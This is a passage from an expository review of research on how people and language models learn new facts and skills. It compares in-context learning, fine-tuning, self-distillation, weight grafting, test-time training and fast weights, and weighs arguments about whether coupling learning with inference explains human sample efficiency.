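People and fine-tuned models differed more on the test. The fine-tuned models got every practised item right but scored at chance when the two names were swapped. Over the whole test, people averaged 90 percent when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most would expect, and 86 percent when it put Presley above Einstein. The fine-tuned models averaged 79 and 73 percent. The human averages cover only the 54 people who were at least 80 percent correct by the end of practice, which excludes a quarter of the participants.

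Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations influenced people less than models. The evidence is weak, because the unexpected order lowered scores by 4.6 points for people and 5.8 for fine-tuned models. The drop was statistically significant only for the models, but there were 180 model runs and 54 people.

People who learned well had often reorganised the facts without being asked. Of the 54 participants, 29 said afterwards that they had kept an explicit ranking in mind during practice, and 37 said they had done so by the test. Those who did scored about ten points higher than the rest and answered faster. The models that learned in context did worse than people on the test, but when Han and McClelland gave one of them the finished ranking as a single line, it scored almost perfectly, so it had lacked only the step of writing the ranking. Newer models often write such summaries themselves,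 as GPT-6 Astra did when it condensed a game's rules into shorthand.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues compared the two ways of learning in one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. One test used 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, one of which named Daphne Barrington as the director of a particular film. The model then had to pick the right name from four, given only the description.

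The model was nearly perfect when all the sentences were in its context window. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing. The training sentences about some other celebrities had ended with their names, so the model had learned to produce those names and chose them whatever the question.

Fine-tuning fails here because it adjusts the weights to predict each word from the words before it. A sentence that begins with Barrington's name trains the model to go from the name to the film, but not from the film to the name. When the sentence is in the context window, the model can use attention to find either one from the other.

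In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on a richer set of facts. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced all the meaningful words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short documents about them. In-context learning was still better at reversing facts and at combining two facts to reach a third. Neither method did well on categories that had only one fact in the documents. A smaller version of the model did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some of these questions, so the advantage depends on how good the model is at learning in context.

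They also taught an invented procedure that rewrites formulas, a little like taking a derivative. In-context learning worked better than fine-tuning with few examples, but it hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving.

Fine-tuning did much better when the training set also included the model's own inferences from the facts. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training sentences in context, prompted it to write rephrasings, reversals and logical consequences of them, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set generalised about as well as in-context learning, and in many cases better. The model could produce these imagined samples because the inferences are easy when the facts are in context.

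### Distilling a context into the weights

Shenfeld and colleagues use the context more directly. Their method, self-distillation, makes two copies of a model and trains one to behave as though it had seen what only the other has seen:

1. The teacher receives a question together with an expert's answer to it.
2. The student receives only the question and writes its own answer.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
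4. Gradient descent moves the student's weights so that its probabilities come closer to the teacher's.

In its basic form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ is the expert's answer, $y$ is what the student writes, and the two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to it. Where the copies agree, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is nothing to correct. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model toward the expert's exact wording even where its own wording was just as good.

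Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, which contained about five times as much text as the articles, gave fully correct answers to 80 percent of the questions about natural disasters. Self-distillation reached 89 percent, close to the 91 percent the model scored when given the article. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, fine-tuning scored 80 percent and self-distillation 98 percent.

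Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in a row: answering science questions, using software tools, and reasoning about medicine. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated as soon as training on the next one began. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills while it learned new ones, although its general abilities still declined a little.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student has to write its answers during training. It also works only if the teacher learns well from its context. With self-distillation, a model with 3 billion weights did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, one with 7 billion did four points better, and one with 14 billion did seven points better.

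*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes many related methods. One extracts lessons from a model's interactions, distils them into its weights, and sends the updated model back to gather more. Patel imagines the same cycle for office work, with a model working beside someone for a week and then distilling what it learned. Opinions differ on how well the method works over many rounds. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) finds that self-distillation works well for specialising in one task but is fragile for continual learning.

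### Why new training damages old skills

Training on new material can erase what a network could do before, as when the network that was learning about penguins lost its knowledge of other animals. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why heavily trained language models are especially prone to it.

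Suppose a network has one part for an old task, one part for a new task, and a gate that decides how much of each input goes to which part. If the gate sends a share $\varepsilon$ of the new task's inputs to the old part, the training signals that reach the old and new parts are in the ratio

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

When the gate gives the old part a 10 percent share, that part gets one-ninth as strong a signal as the new part. At 40 percent, it gets two-thirds as strong a signal. Long training on the old task biases the gate toward the old part, so later training overwrites more of what is stored there.

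Their tests on OLMo 3, whose developers published copies from every stage of training, fit this account. Each stage after pretraining made the model harder to fine-tune.

Wu and colleagues therefore do the new training on an earlier copy of the model, the donor, and transplant the result. They fine-tune the donor, subtract its old weights from its new ones, and add a scaled-down version of the difference to the finished model:

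$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{finished}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{donor, tuned}} - \theta_{\text{donor}})$$

$\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If the new material is very different from what the finished model does, they also undo the changes to the small fraction of weights that matter most for its old skills.

They tested this method, called grafting, on 1,125 facts about an invented world. They wrote each fact as questions and answers in eight phrasings, and mixed these with 1,533 worked mathematics solutions. A model with 1.7 billion weights then answered new phrasings of the questions almost perfectly and did at least as well as before on competition mathematics. Fine-tuning taught it the facts equally well but made it worse at mathematics. Self-distillation preserved its mathematical ability but taught it fewer facts, and each training step took ten times as long as with grafting.

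This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, but their results suggest part of the reason. One of their models was too weak to teach itself, and the model in the invented-world test was even smaller. Size can't be the whole explanation, because self-distillation also did worse than grafting when Wu and colleagues taught hard mathematics to a model with 8 billion weights.

Grafting is better evidence about forgetting than about sample efficiency. The model still trained on eight phrasings of every fact, and the researchers found the best $\lambda$ by trying many values and testing the old and new skills each time.

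### Updating the weights while reading

Self-distillation and grafting change the weights after the experience. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) update them while the model is still reading. Their transformer can attend only to the last 8,000 tokens, so it has to store anything older in its weights.

The model reads 1,000 tokens at a time and predicts each one before it sees it. It then takes one step of gradient descent on its average error:

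$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W$ is the set of weights that can change, $b$ is the batch size of 1,000 tokens, $\ell_t$ is the error on token $t$, and the sum runs over the batch. The model's weights are updated 128 times over a text of 128,000 tokens. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a fixed layer beside it to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

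Pretraining also prepares the model for these updates. The model updates its weights as it reads each training text, and pretraining adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts well after the updates. In a small demonstration, the updates barely helped without this preparation, but with it they worked nearly as well as full attention.

At 128,000 tokens, a self-updating model with 3 billion weights predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer that could attend to the whole text, and read it 2.7 times as fast. Training was 3.4 times slower than usual at 8,000 tokens, the length at which most pretraining happens. The model also lost exact details, which Tandon and colleagues compare to a student remembering the intuition from a lecture but not the words. In three tests of finding a particular item in 128,000 tokens of text, the ordinary transformer succeeded 99, 86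 and 64 percent of the time, and the self-updating model 6, 5 and 3 percent.

At 8,000 tokens, where both models could see the whole text, updating the weights while reading lowered the loss by only 0.018 from about 2.83, or less than 1 percent, compared with making inferences from the text alone. In these tests, the weights returned to their starting values before each new text, so the model kept nothing from earlier texts.

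### Fast weights

An older idea, fast weights, gives a network some connections that change from moment to moment alongside others that change only in training. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, added fast weights to small transformers, at under 5 percent extra computation. Each fast weight starts at zero and changes after every token. In the Hebbian version, the rule is

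$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,w + \eta\,\alpha\,p\,q$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the activities at the two ends of the connection. Training sets $\alpha$, the connection's own learning rate, in advance. The network sets $\eta$ as it goes, so it can learn strongly at some moments and hardly at all at others, much as dopamine does in a brain. A second version replaces $p\,q$ with the gradient of an error signal that the network generates for itself.

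| Task | No fast weights | Hebbian | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a sequence after a delay, correct | 72.1% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Classifying photos after one example of each of five kinds | 28.9% | 31.9% | 27.4% |
| The same with handwritten characters | 19.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% |
| Working out a numerical rule from ten examples, error | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| Remembering five pairs of cues and rewards, error | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.064 |

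The gains are small, and with three runs per method, some can't be distinguished from noise. Random guessing would give 20 percent accuracy on the classification tasks, so none of these networks learned much from one example. The network without fast weights did best on the simplest task. In a deeper network, the gradient version became unstable.

Chaudhary also cites results for recurrent networks, which lack a transformer's attention. On the photo task, Hebbian fast weights raised the recurrent networks' accuracy from 39.9 to 55.5 percent, a gain of nearly 16 points, compared with 3 points for the transformer. One explanation is that attention already provides most of the benefit of fast weights.

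Hummos, del Río and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based inference of abstract task representations for generalization in neural networks*, used gradient descent to adapt a trained network without changing its weights. They first trained a small recurrent network to predict numbers that clustered around either 0.2 or 0.8, with an extra input indicating the current cluster. They then froze the weights, withdrew that information, and let gradient descent adjust only the extra input to reduce the network's errors. The network could then follow switches between the two clusters. It also handled unseen clusters better than an ordinary network did, and forgot less during training.

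Gradient descent was quick here because it had to find only two numbers. Similarly, a person adapting to a rotated cursor has to find only an angle.

### Training on the test puzzle

Weight updates have helped most on the original ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids and must supply the missing half of another pair. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT trained a copy of a language model on each puzzle before it attempted an answer. As Tandon and colleagues explain, the system trains on many variations of the worked examples. A puzzle with three examples gives three practice puzzles, because each example can serve as the question. Rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids produces more practice puzzles.

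The extra step raised accuracy to as much as six times that of the same model without it. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53 percent of a public set of puzzles. There were still about three real samples, and the system's designers supplied the knowledge that a rule usually still holds when colours or orientation change. The designers of the altered Sudoku network had supplied similar knowledge about digits.

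The games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to train on during the test because they come with no worked examples, so a model would have to learn from the results of its own moves. Some entrants in the 2026 competition updated weights during the test, but Frieder's high-scoring entry did not, and neither did the commercial models that used no more actions than people did. Updating weights during the test therefore seems most useful for models that are weak at learning in context.

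### What coupling would have to explain

*LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience* (Lee, 2024) illustrates the claim that people learn quickly because their brains change connections while they think. It describes how Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Newman tried examples, noticed patterns, abandoned some ideas, and gradually developed a feel for the problem that helped him choose what to try next. In Lee's terms, his brain was doing training and inference at once.

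Lee also thought a language model was unlikely to learn a new concept from its context. The 2026 games contradict this, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. A model with fixed weights can work out a rule but can't keep it, and fine-tuning can store a rule but can't work one out. A brain does both together, so each conclusion improves the next one.

In the chess experiment, models with fixed weights took two rounds to pass 90 percent, people took ten, and models whose weights changed took 35. So changing a model's weights is neither necessary for fast learning nor enough to ensure it.

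During pretraining, a network makes a prediction and changes its weights in the same step, trillions of times, yet pretraining needs a great deal of data. Doing both at once is therefore not enough to learn from few examples.

The strongest version of the argument is therefore that a person works out what an experience means before storing the conclusion, whereas ordinary training stores the raw experience. Prospective configuration describes how a brain might do this, by letting its activity settle on a better answer before any connection changes. Self-distillation does something similar in a language model. The teacher processes the experience in context, and training changes the student's weights to match the teacher's outputs.

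The evidence for this version is good but modest in size. After self-distillation, a model answered 98 percent of the indirect questions about disasters correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. Training on written-out inferences fixed most failures to reverse a fact. These are large gains in generalisation but not thousandfold savings in samples, and the conclusions came from a pretrained model.

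### Why a brain may need it and a transformer may not

Patel gives the best argument for coupling. He says that humans have no separation between parameters and activations, and that they turn experience into compact knowledge rather than keeping an ever-growing store of recent memories.

Brains distinguish what is currently active from what they have stored. The amnesic patient H.M., for example, lost a number as soon as he stopped rehearsing it. His case also shows how little a brain can hold in activity alone. Someone who plays an unfamiliar game for eight minutes can't rehearse every move, so they have to store the important ones in connections between neurons or lose them. But a transformer can keep the whole game in its context window.

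The brain may thus use plasticity in place of a context window. If so, coupling would explain how people learn a game in minutes but not why they need fewer samples than a machine, since a machine can get the same benefit from its context window.

That stops being true once the experience no longer fits in the context. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context. In training, it stored only about 0.075 bits per token in its weights, 35 million times less. An employee who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour for six months of eight-hour days takes in about 2 million words. At one token per word, keeping them all in context would take 640 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the model's weights. Newer designs compress the context, but compression loses detail, so a learner needs some way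 to decide what to keep.

Coupling therefore explains what happens over weeks better than what happens over minutes. The clearest case is retention, which can look like faster learning. Suppose someone learns 20 related tasks, the first takes 100 samples, and each task after that takes 10 percent fewer than the one before. The twentieth takes about 14 samples, and all 20 take about 880. A learner that starts afresh each time needs 100 for the twentieth and 2,000 in total. Measuring only the last task would make the first learner look seven times as efficient, although both needed 100 samples for the first task.

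Skills that take months of practice are a harder case. Patel compares learning from notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then pass written advice to the next. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thezvi doubts that the comparison is fair to a model that can read millions of tokens of advice and write its own tools, such as a program to operate a robot that plays the saxophone. That reply works for skills that can be expressed in words or code. But the players who kept improving at aiming a mouse over 100 days did not lack advice, and most of what they gained would be hard to write down.

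Coupling doesn't explain the fastest human learning. People who heard one sentence about a rotated cursor corrected for it almost from the first reach, and people who saw one image of a new object could often recognise it in the next image. The sentence and the image were useful because of what people already knew. Coupling also doesn't explain why fine-tuned models fail to reverse a fact, since models trained on written-out inferences can reverse facts with the same learning rule.

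### The case that the comparison is wrong

Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that training corresponds to evolution, which was also slow, data-hungry and forgetful, so it is a mistake to compare its speed with that of human learning. On this view, a person's learning corresponds to what a model does with its context. If so, the model's missing plasticity is a difference in hardware, and the fair comparison is between a person and a model in the middle of a conversation, where the model now often does better.

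The main difficulty is the limited size of the genome. Buckman concedes that a language model has more weights than human DNA could describe, and that it starts a conversation knowing far more than a newborn does. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* makes nearly the same argument as Buckman, but its writer later withdrew most of it. A commenter there estimated that 99.9 percent of what a person's synapses hold comes from that person's own experience. People must therefore learn within one lifetime much of what a model learns in pretraining. Learning in context is a good match for the minutes a person spends on a new game but a poor one for a childhood, which permanently changes the brain.

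Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then making an efficient update, which is not very different in kind from reinforcement learning. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning enough from each update, but are improving at both. If he is right, continued progress in ordinary training would narrow the gap without any new principle.

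A long series of related tasks could distinguish between these views. People and three versions of one pretrained model would learn 50 new games over a few weeks, with the same rules recurring in different combinations. One version would keep written notes, one would distil each day's play into its weights overnight, and one would update its weights during every game. If coupling makes learning faster, the version that updates during play should need the fewest actions even in the first game. If coupling mainly preserves what a learner has worked out, all three should do equally well at first, and the version with notes should fall behind only when its notes become too long to use.
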